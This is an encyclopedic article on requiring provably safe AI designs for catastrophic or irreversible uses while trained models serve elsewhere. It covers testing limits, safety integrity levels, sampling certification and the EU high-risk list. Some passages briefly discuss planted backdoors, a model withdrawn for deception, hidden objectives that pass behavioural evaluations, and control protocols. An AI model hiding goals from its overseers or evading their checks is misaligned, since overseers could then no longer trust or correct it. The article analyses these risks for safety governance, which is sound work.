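# Reserving assurable AI designs for high-stakes uses while trained models serve elsewhere

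## Trained models, assurable designs and the proposal to divide work between them

Reserving assurable designs for high-stakes uses is a proposal in AI safety and governance. It would require any AI system whose failure would be catastrophic or irreversible to have a design that lets engineers show it is safe. Ordinary AI systems, which get their abilities from training on data, could do everything else. The proposal responds to a practical objection to requiring safety proofs for AI in general, which is that systems that can be proved safe cannot compete with other systems. Supporters reply that only some AI work needs such evidence, so the competitive disadvantage would fall on only some systems.

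A *trained model* is an AI system, usually a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a specification engineers wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are trained models. They are also *general-purpose models*, because people can use them for many tasks that the developer did not choose in advance. An *assurable design* is a system whose structure provides evidence, beyond tests of its behaviour, for a stated safety claim.

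### How a trained model comes to behave as it does

A neural network is in effect a very large formula. It turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers, combines them through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result into an output. Billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, control this arithmetic. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It repeatedly compares the network's output with the data and adjusts the weights so that the next output fits slightly better. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a US Senate subcommittee that training involves quintillions or more of these small adjustments. Much of the thinking behind the proposal comes from his work.

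A language model is trained on text to predict the next word. According to Russell, version 3.5 of ChatGPT had 175 billion weights, was trained on several hundred billion words, and predicted each word from the 3,000 or so before it. It then had two more rounds of training. In the first, paid people held conversations in pairs, with one playing the machine, and the model learned to imitate that person's answers. In the second, thousands of people ranked possible answers on qualities such as accuracy and politeness, and training made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that ranked high. This made dangerous or offensive answers rarer but did not eliminate them. Training on the rankings changed the weights, which jointly produce everything the model does, and nobody wrote a rule against bad answers for the network to execute.

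The developer can inspect the weights but learns very little from them. A single weight does not stand for anything like "maximum dose" or "never reveal this". What the model does with an input depends on how billions of weights interact, and in practice the way to find out is to run the model, which shows its behavior only for that input. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, and Russell compares their field to neuroscience with better instruments.

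Trained models sometimes fail on new inputs. Changing a few pixels of a photograph, in a way a person can't see, can make an image classifier put it in any category an attacker wants. Programs that play the board game Go far better than the human champion lose to ordinary players who adopt an unusual but legal style. *Safe AI*, a set of slides by Russell, shows one such game, in which a human rated about 2,300 gave a nine-stone head start to a program rated about 5,200. The human champion is rated about 3,800. The program had presumably met few opponents who played that way, and its rating did not reveal the weakness.

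Testing finds many such faults but misses others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Tests did catch a problem in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the model it had meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because test results showed that it was deceptive, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Even then, OpenAI learned of the deception by observing a model it had already trained. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors showed that whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor in it that its buyer cannot detect. Goldwasser has since co-founded RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, whose founders hold that testing is crucial for finding failures but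 cannot establish that whole classes of them are absent.

### Designs whose properties follow from their parts

For most of its history AI research worked another way. Researchers broke intelligent behaviour into parts, described each part mathematically, and put the parts together, much as aeronautical or nuclear engineers do. They could usually predict whether a change to the design would help, Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, recalls. Russell wants to recover that property for modern systems, under the name *well-founded AI*. His slides give it four features:

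- It builds on components with a defined meaning, such as statements in logic or in a probabilistic programming language.
- Engineers derive the properties of the whole system from the components and from the rules for combining them.
- Verified software lies underneath, meaning software that someone has proved to match its specification.
- The system runs in a secure digital environment, where hardware refuses programs that lack a certificate of safety.

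A probabilistic programming language lets an engineer write down assumptions about the world, with their uncertainty, as a short program. One of Russell's examples looks for people who run many fake accounts on a site where users trade with and recommend one another. One line of the program sets the share of honest people at around 95 percent. Another gives each honest person one login and each dishonest person a widely varying number, typically about a hundred. A further line sets a 99 percent chance that two logins with the same dishonest owner recommend each other after a transaction. A standard inference algorithm then works out from the site's records which logins probably share an owner. An engineer who thinks a hundred is too many knows which line to change and what the change means, which is not true of any weight in a neural network.

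The method scales further than the example suggests. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) reports that the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began as a probabilistic program that took a few minutes to write, and that in operation it may handle hundreds of thousands of random variables. Well-founded AI also allows learning. Russell expects systems to learn many of their components from data, though people must still be able to state what the components mean. He also expects deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to connect these systems to cameras and microphones.

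### Guaranteed safe AI and its three parts

Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Russell, define a *guaranteed safe* AI system by the evidence for its safety. The system must come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is the program or procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. A *guarantee* is a proof, or a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, that holds under stated assumptions. They also accept a weaker form, an estimate that converges on a true bound as computing time grows. They rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Ad hoc testing ranks at 1, automated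 attempts to provoke failures rank at 4, and strong guarantees begin at 8.

For example, in a hypothetical and much simplified insulin pump system, a trained model reads the patient's glucose level and proposes a dose. A dose limiter, written in a few lines of ordinary code, sits between the model and the pump.

The safety specification is that no dose may take the patient's glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The world model has four assumptions: the sensor is off by at most 20, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 50, the limiter knows how much earlier insulin is still active, and nothing except insulin lowers glucose. Write *g* for the reading and *a* for the units still active. The limiter then permits a dose *d* only if

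*d* ≤ (*g* − 20 − 70) / 50 − *a*

and permits none when the right-hand side is negative. At a reading of 180, with half a unit active, the ceiling is 1.3 units. If the trained model proposes 6, the patient gets 1.3. The verifier's job is to show that the limiter's code really enforces this inequality, and that under the four assumptions the inequality keeps glucose at 70 or above for every reading and every proposal. The trained model's weights never enter the proof. This is a real difference from well-founded AI: Dalrymple and colleagues do not mind how the core AI came about, or whether anyone can interpret it, so long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe.

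The guarantee in this example depends on the world model and the specification. If the patient goes for a run, glucose falls for a reason that the world model omits, and the proof no longer applies. The specification is also incomplete, since a pump that never delivered any insulin would satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for accounting for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a system proved safe within it will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A pump that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. The guaranteed probability of a year without a violation is then only about 90 percent if ε is one in a million, and 99.99 percent if ε is one in a billion.

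Some people who worry a great deal about AI reject proof as a goal for this reason. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers no, because a proof need not govern what an AI does in a world that the people who wrote the proof may have misunderstood. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every way of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that writing those beliefs down in a world model at least lets a regulator challenge them.

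### The competitiveness objection

The *competitiveness objection* is the claim that whoever gives up trained models for assurable designs will lose to those who keep them. Most of the case for it can be drawn from the writings of people who favour assurable designs. Much of the value of AI lies in generality. Russell's 2022 essay puts the benefits of general-purpose AI far above those of any collection of narrow systems, and values the rise in living standards it could bring at $13.5 quadrillion. Assurable methods, though, do best on narrow tasks. Engineers can write a formal rule against collisions for a robot, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to formalise "harmful" advice for a chatbot. They also acknowledge that strong guarantees, even for simple properties of software, currently require a great deal of highly specialised labour.

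People in the field call such extra costs a *safety tax*. A firm that accepts these costs releases its product later and loses customers to rivals that do not, so it earns less and has less to spend on its next product. Economists have modelled such a race among firms developing artificial general intelligence. As the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes it, the central tradeoff is that resources spent on moving faster cannot go to safety. Governments face the same pressure, with military power at stake as well as revenue. Accepting the costs may not even make the careful party safer, because the world ends up running on its rival's systems.

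Events since 2022 have helped the objectors. That year, Russell predicted that the coming decade would probably see a swing away from end-to-end deep learning and back towards modular systems with defined meanings. Four years into the decade, the leading laboratories still compete with large trained models. In *AI*, a conference talk, Russell (2024) described the industry as claiming that it cannot make high-confidence statements about safety, so any rule requiring them would hand the world to China. He replied that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements, and that this is their problem and not the human race's. He may be right about who is to blame, but that does not reduce the cost of building an assurable design.

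### The division proposed in reply

Advocates of the proposed division accept much of this and try to limit where it matters. They would require an assurable design for certain uses, components or models, called the *strict tier*, and allow trained models elsewhere. A hospital could go on drafting letters with a chatbot, but its insulin pumps would need something like the limiter. The safety tax would apply to the limiter, and the developer would keep the commercial benefit of the chatbot. Advocates disagree over whether to define the tier by field of use, by component within a system (as with the pump) or by the model's capability.

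There are several versions of the idea. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. OpenAI has suggested that users of its models avoid high-stakes uses, which also divides the work in a sense. Russell objected in his 2023 testimony that this puts the burden on users who may care little about risks to others. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden on developers, above some threshold of risk or capability. Their paper grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, where four of them discovered how similar their plans were.

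Russell came close to this division in a 2024 talk when he described *formal oracles*, AI systems whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a proof or calculation. He suggested that if the choice were ever between shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff", confining AI to this role might be a third option that still yields safer cars and better medicine. He treated this as a fallback, and maintained in the same talk that AI exceeding human abilities must be provably beneficial, without exempting any class of systems.

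The research behind the strict tier has also gained support. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists Russell as a 2022 fellow and describes his project on provably safe general-purpose AI as an "alternative bet" to deep learning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme funds work on it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, has proposed risk tiers that require more evidence for more capable systems. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends narrow, specialised models for uses in engineering, medicine, law and finance, and treats their inability to answer questions outside their field as a safety feature. These are still trained models, so the paper's proposal divides AI by breadth and sets a standard short of a guarantee.

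As an argument, the proposal has four premises:

1. Regulators and developers can identify the uses that need a guarantee.
2. Assurable designs can do those jobs.
3. Rules and technical checks can keep trained models out of those jobs, except where an assurable design contains them.
4. The cost that remains is small enough for a firm or a country to bear without losing to its rivals.

If all four premises hold, a society can have guarantees where failure would be catastrophic or irreversible and still compete everywhere else. The second premise has drawn much of the technical criticism. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists objections that nobody will get good enough world models, guarantees or specifications. The premises also affect one another. Placing many uses in the strict tier under the first premise makes the fourth harder to satisfy. Where assurable designs do a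 job badly, the people responsible for it have a reason to use a general-purpose model without the required evidence. Such use is called *leakage*, and the third premise rules it out.

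## What makes a failure catastrophic or irreversible, and how much evidence it calls for

The proposal's first premise is that regulators and developers can identify the uses that need a guarantee. The usual test is whether failure would be catastrophic or irreversible. A failure can be one without being the other.

### Severity and irreversibility

*Severity* is the amount of harm a failure does, measured in deaths, injuries or money. A harm is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier state, or something equally good, at a bearable cost.

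In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The largest American companies lost more than $5 billion, by one estimate. Technicians had most of the machines running again within days, so the failure, though severe, was largely reversible. A hospital chatbot that publishes one patient's diagnosis does much less harm, but that harm is irreversible because nobody can make the diagnosis secret again.

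The proposal's wording allows two readings of "irreversible", and the cost of the strict tier depends heavily on which one a regulator adopts. If a single death counts as irreversible, the tier covers insulin pumps, cars, lifts and a large share of medical devices, including many that could never kill more than one person at a time. If "irreversible" means that a whole society could not recover, the tier covers only a few uses, such as the control of nuclear weapons. Neither reading covers small harms that add up over millions of users.

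### From severity to a tolerable failure rate

The worse an accident would be, the lower the frequency safety engineers will tolerate, and that numerical limit determines how reliable each protective device must be. The best-known scheme is in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It combines the severity of a harm with its probability to define four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, *AI at work*, 2021).

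Suppose that excess pressure in a chemical tank would cause an explosion that kills several workers, and that the regulator will tolerate one such explosion in 100,000 years. The pressure gets too high about once in 20 years. The relief system must then fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it has to act, which puts it at SIL 3. If a village stood next to the plant and the regulator tolerated only one explosion in a million years, the limit would be one failure in 50,000, or SIL 4.

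For functions that work continuously, such as flight control, the standard counts failures per hour instead. The last column of the table gives the failure-free running time needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a continuous function meets its level. The figures come from Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015).

| Level | Failures per demand, fewer than | Failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free hours needed |
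|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The rates in the table apply to a whole safety function and to random failures, such as a part wearing out. IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, because a faulty program fails every time the same conditions recur. For software it therefore recommends development practices that become stricter at each level. It is unclear whether those practices achieve the rates in the table. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it astonishing that the standard's users still could not agree on what following the practices shows.

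Some regulators also limit how often accidents may happen based on how many people they would kill. They use a *frequency–number curve*, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents at a site that would kill at least *N* people against *N*. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites allowed accidents killing at least ten people no more than once in 100,000 years, and those killing at least 100 people no more than once in ten million years. An accident that killed ten times as many people had to be a hundred times rarer, so the guideline gave large accidents more weight than their share of deaths.

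These curves were made for chemical plants and airports. If the Dutch line were extended to eight billion deaths, it would permit human extinction about once in 6 × 10²² years. No conceivable evidence could show that a system meets that limit, so the method is unusable for the worst outcomes.

### Thresholds in AI law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced general-purpose model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident (enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without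 meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The figure of 50 is a political choice, and an earlier version of the bill set it at 100, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly.

The definition does not mention irreversibility or give a probability. The British proposal also starts at 50 deaths, but it limits such events to once in 5,000 years. SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own risk thresholds, publish them and follow them. One company could accept a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of catastrophe and another a one-in-a-million chance, and both could comply. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no California rule sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident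 reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice published in 2025 explains how to meet them. The four such risks it names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code define measurable risk tiers and decide which are acceptable, so here too the company sets the threshold. The code also lists difficulty of reversal among the features that can make a risk systemic, and the Act counts a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident. The Act thus requires a disruption of infrastructure to have both properties, while either would be enough for the proposed strict tier.

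Regulators have a reason to leave out probabilities when a risk is hard to estimate. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities who wanted AI risk tiers based on likelihood and severity, as in nuclear power and aviation. They thought this feasible for cyberattacks, which have a long record of incidents. The severity of losing control of an AI system seemed much harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so widely. For such risks they recommended tiers based on concrete scenarios. Regulators can use a scenario to place an application in the strict tier, but not to decide whether a system in that tier may fail once in a thousand years or once in a million.

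### What irreversibility adds

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that irreversible choices call for extra caution even from people who are not especially afraid of risk. They considered a natural area that could be preserved or developed.

Suppose a government is thinking of damming a canyon. Compared with leaving the canyon alone, the dam would bring a benefit of 10 in the first decade. By the end of that decade the government will know the dam's value for all later years, which is equally likely to be a gain of 100 or, if the canyon turns out to be precious, a loss of 80. The expected value of building now is

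10 + (½ × 100) − (½ × 80) = 20.

This is positive, so a government that only compares building now with never building will build. If it waits, it gives up the 10 but can see the news before deciding. It will then build only if the news is good, so waiting has an expected value of ½ × 100 = 50, which is 30 more than building now. Waiting without learning anything would have an expected value of only 10, so the chance to act on the news is worth 40. Economists call this *quasi-option value*.

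The result depends on the dam being permanent. If engineers could remove it at a cost of 15, building now would be worth 10 + 50 − 7.5 = 52.5, slightly more than waiting. It also depends on the news arriving while the government waits. AI companies can learn about a model's faults from its use, and they often cite this to defend early release. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can learn this way and still withdraw the model, whereas it cannot recall the copies once it publishes the weights.

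The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this reasoning in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) to repair the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle forbids any activity that might do serious harm until someone proves it safe. Sunstein objects that forbidding an activity can also do serious harm, so the strong principle rules out every option, including doing nothing. He replaces it with two narrower principles. When a harm would be irreversible, society should be willing to pay something to keep its options open while it learns more. When a harm would be catastrophic, regulators should take it seriously even if its probability is low or impossible to estimate, though they must still consider what the precautions cost.

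Critics can turn Sunstein's objection against his own principles, because inaction can be irreversible too. For example, a diabetic may die while a regulator waits for proof about a better pump. Sunstein accepts that there may be irreversible losses on both sides. In the canyon example, the 10 lost by waiting is also permanent, and the calculation already counts it. If the first decade's benefit were 50 instead of 10, building now would be worth 60 and would beat waiting. The objection therefore does not defeat the principle, but someone has to estimate the losses from delay. The case for demanding a guarantee before use is strongest when failure would remove later choices for everyone, and weaker for a device that would save lives now and that its maker can recall.

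### How much testing a low failure rate takes

The obvious way to show that a system meets a regulator's tolerable failure rate is to run it and count the failures. If *p* is the probability of failure in one trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in a hundred. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

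The usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion flight hours. Testing to that level takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the limit is not extravagant. If one critical system on each aircraft just met it, a fleet of 1,000 would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

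Littlewood and Strigini also show that someone who begins with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will survive another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, that observer should put the chance that it will survive the next million at about one in a thousand.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli started from a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which takes about ten billion hours to test, and looked for ways to reduce that time. Programmers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, so reliability improves as testing continues. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of this improvement to data from six programs. They estimated that just finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would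 take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. It takes this long because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures.

They then considered redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and the majority answer wins, the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. When each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict, because inputs that are difficult for one team are difficult for others too. Engineers can't establish independence at such low failure rates by testing, since a shared failure that occurs once in ten million hours would probably not appear in a century of tests.

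Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 months. This exception matters more for AI than it did for aircraft, because a company can put millions of questions to a language model in a day. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the tests resemble real use and whether the program that marks the answers can detect a failure.

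Ladkin shows how strict these conditions are. The bound holds only if future inputs have the same distribution as the test inputs and every failure has been detected. Some critical software has a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its job, and a rare combination of inputs switches that mode on. A user whose inputs match the test record except for that combination will see failures that nobody could have expected from the record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

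### Evidence from the design

Evidence about a program's structure can support a different kind of claim. A test record supports a statement about how often the program fails, whereas a proof or a thorough review supports a statement that the program has no dangerous faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express confidence in that second statement as a probability. Suppose it is 99 percent. A program without faults never fails, so the chance of getting through *n* hours safely is

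0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the hourly failure probability if there is a fault after all. However large *n* becomes, the result stays above 99 percent. By comparison, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees 100,000 hours of failure-free testing should put the chance of surviving a further billion hours at about one in 10,000. For systems that must almost never fail, this difference pushes engineers towards evidence from the design.

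The 99 percent is much harder to justify. By the reasoning in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, someone with no other information would need to see a development method succeed in all of 98 projects before expecting a 99 percent chance of success in the next. A proof can justify more confidence, but its specification or world model may be wrong, and the proof itself may contain errors. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Programs that check proofs have made errors in the proofs themselves much rarer.

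Civil aviation shows that design evidence can be strong but depends on a good specification. Its software standard, DO-178C, requires the most critical programs to meet 71 objectives, such as tracing each piece of code to a requirement. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no recorded airliner crash has been due to a failure in software certified under the standard. That record excludes crashes in which the software worked as specified, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control function pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

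Engineers also have to plan for this kind of evidence from the start. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that formal proof is feasible only for systems designed to allow it. Nobody designs the weights of a large neural network that way. Levy and Perl note that exact methods for proving a network's properties become unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons.

### Certifying a black box by sampling

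Levy and Perl think that regulators can get a safety certificate for a trained model without evidence from its design. Their scheme would fill the gap left by SB 53. A regulator first publicly sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations the system must handle, ε. The developer then tests the model by sampling, without looking at its weights. The model gets a certificate if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

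The example is a car's emergency braking system, which must recognise pedestrians. The tester starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For each copy, the tester records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause a mistake, even if no copy caused one. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

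The method has performed well on small networks. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, where exact calculation is possible, its estimates were within 1 percent of the true values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But Levy and Perl propose to certify the braking system to one failure in a billion hours, and the difficulties that Butler and Finelli described apply again at that level.

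The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. Levy and Perl say that it lets a developer calculate the necessary sample in advance, but they do not give the result for this case. Treating δ as a probability per picture, a margin of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence requires

ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures.

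At a million pictures a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures and finding none would require only 4.6 billion pictures.

Assuming a normal distribution saves work for each picture, but only by extrapolation. A one-in-a-billion score lies six standard deviations from the mean, while a sample of 1,000 copies typically reaches a little past three. A statistical test can confirm that the scores follow a bell curve only in the region the sample covers, and the dangerous failures lie far outside it.

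The certificate has further limits, most of which Levy and Perl state. It covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, such as altering a few well-chosen pixels. It stops applying when conditions move outside ε, for example in weather that the tests did not include. Levy and Perl suggest a runtime monitor to detect the change and bring the car to a safe stop, but then safety in unfamiliar conditions depends on the monitor, which needs evidence of its own. Language models often fail the check for a normal distribution when the disturbance is a typing error, and the method then gives no formal guarantee. The braking example is a proof of concept and does not report a measured failure rate for any real car.

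The approach is promising for modest requirements. With a margin of one in a thousand, the same formula requires 2.3 million pictures, which a developer could manage. Sampling could give regulators numerical estimates of failure rates for many ordinary uses of trained models, as long as nobody is attacking the system and conditions stay within the tested range. The case for design evidence still holds where a failure must be extremely rare.

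### What behavioural tests cannot show

This arithmetic assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider models for which that may be false. Regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, which are goals it pursues while concealing them from its developer. A model that hides such a goal throughout an evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one. If both kinds are certain to pass, passing is no evidence of which kind a model is. More tests would not help, whereas with random failures each extra test passed lowers the bound a little.

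Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to claims that something is absent. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and can put bounds on bias or on sensitivity to specified disturbances. They distinguish advanced AI models from aircraft and medical devices, which regulators approve on the basis of probabilities. Engineers know fairly well how such machines fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions they meet, but advanced AI models have no comparable limits.

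The argument is weaker if models are bad at hiding their objectives. OpenAI's tests revealed that the model meant to become GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without examining a model's internals. One success does not show that evaluators routinely do this, because a model that hid its objectives well would not have appeared in the news.

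They would supplement behavioural tests with evidence from inside the network. In one study they cite, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Independent evaluators rarely get the access needed for such checks, and the largest models are still too big to examine fully in secure conditions. The accuracy is also modest by the standards of safety engineering, where a protective device that missed 1 to 5 percent of the events it was meant to stop would reach only SIL 1.

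Another response is to make safety independent of the model's aims. Seth and Sankarapu discuss *control protocols*, which are ways of using a model that limit the harm it can do even if it has hidden aims. They object that the laws often concern the model itself, which a protocol does not address. That is a reasonable objection to relying on protocols to meet those laws, but it matters less for the strict tier, where the goal is to prevent the harm. The insulin pump's dose limiter caps the dose regardless of why the model proposed it, so the proof needs no claim about hidden aims.

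## Dividing by field of use

The most familiar way to define the strict tier is by field of use. A regulator names fields or tasks, such as medicine, bail decisions or power supply, and applies stricter rules to any AI system used in them. Most of these fields already have regulators who know what can go wrong, so the boundary is fairly easy to announce and enforce.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

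In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants to keep *black boxes* out of decisions that deeply affect people's lives. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An *interpretable* model has a restricted form that a person can follow, such as a short list of rules.

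Many developers keep the black box and add a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation can't match the black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which.

Her main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs. If the people who enter them mistype 1 percent, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). An algorithm called CORELS produced a much simpler model from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

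- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- a person of any age with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, its rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds only rules that reduce errors by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try one by one, so CORELS uses theorems to discard whole groups of them. It can then prove that no list scores better than the one it found. For the Florida data, this took less than a minute.

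Rudin calls it a "myth" that interpretable models must be less accurate. In her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not found a high-stakes use that needed a complete black box. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped more, because it led the team to errors in the data. She therefore suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which anyone who deploys a black box must first prove that no interpretable model comes close to its accuracy. Hardly anyone could prove that, so the rule would amount to a ban.

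The usual reply is that Rudin's claim holds mainly for *structured data*, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests, and she largely agrees. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. COMPAS is also a weaker example than it looks because, by her own account, experts designed it by hand and it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a simple model can match a secret one, but not that it could match a large neural network at reading scans or free text.

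Rudin's argument is still somewhat persuasive for images. Researchers found that a network trained on X-rays was using the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. She argues that an interpretable model would have exposed the mistake. That is a good reason to want one, but it doesn't show that it would be as accurate.

Interpretability is also weaker than a guarantee. Anyone can read the three rules and know what the model will predict for any defendant, but not how often those predictions are wrong. CORELS's proof covers only how well the rules fit past records. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about roughly 65 percent of the Broward County defendants, so a model of similar accuracy is wrong for roughly one defendant in three. Rudin's rule would allow that model, although its error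 rate is too high even for SIL 1.

### The European Union's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed official division of AI systems by field of use. Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as "high-risk", and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both with examples.

One way is through Annex I, which lists product safety laws for machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices, cars, aircraft and other goods. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. A *safety component* either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. It is meant to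 save energy, but it counts as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns when to switch the heating on does not count, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold or increase the bill.

The other way is through Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The developer's stated purpose decides whether a system is on the list, and a company that later changes the purpose can take on the developer's duties. A system on the list is exempt if it does one of four things:

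- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting forms by type.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
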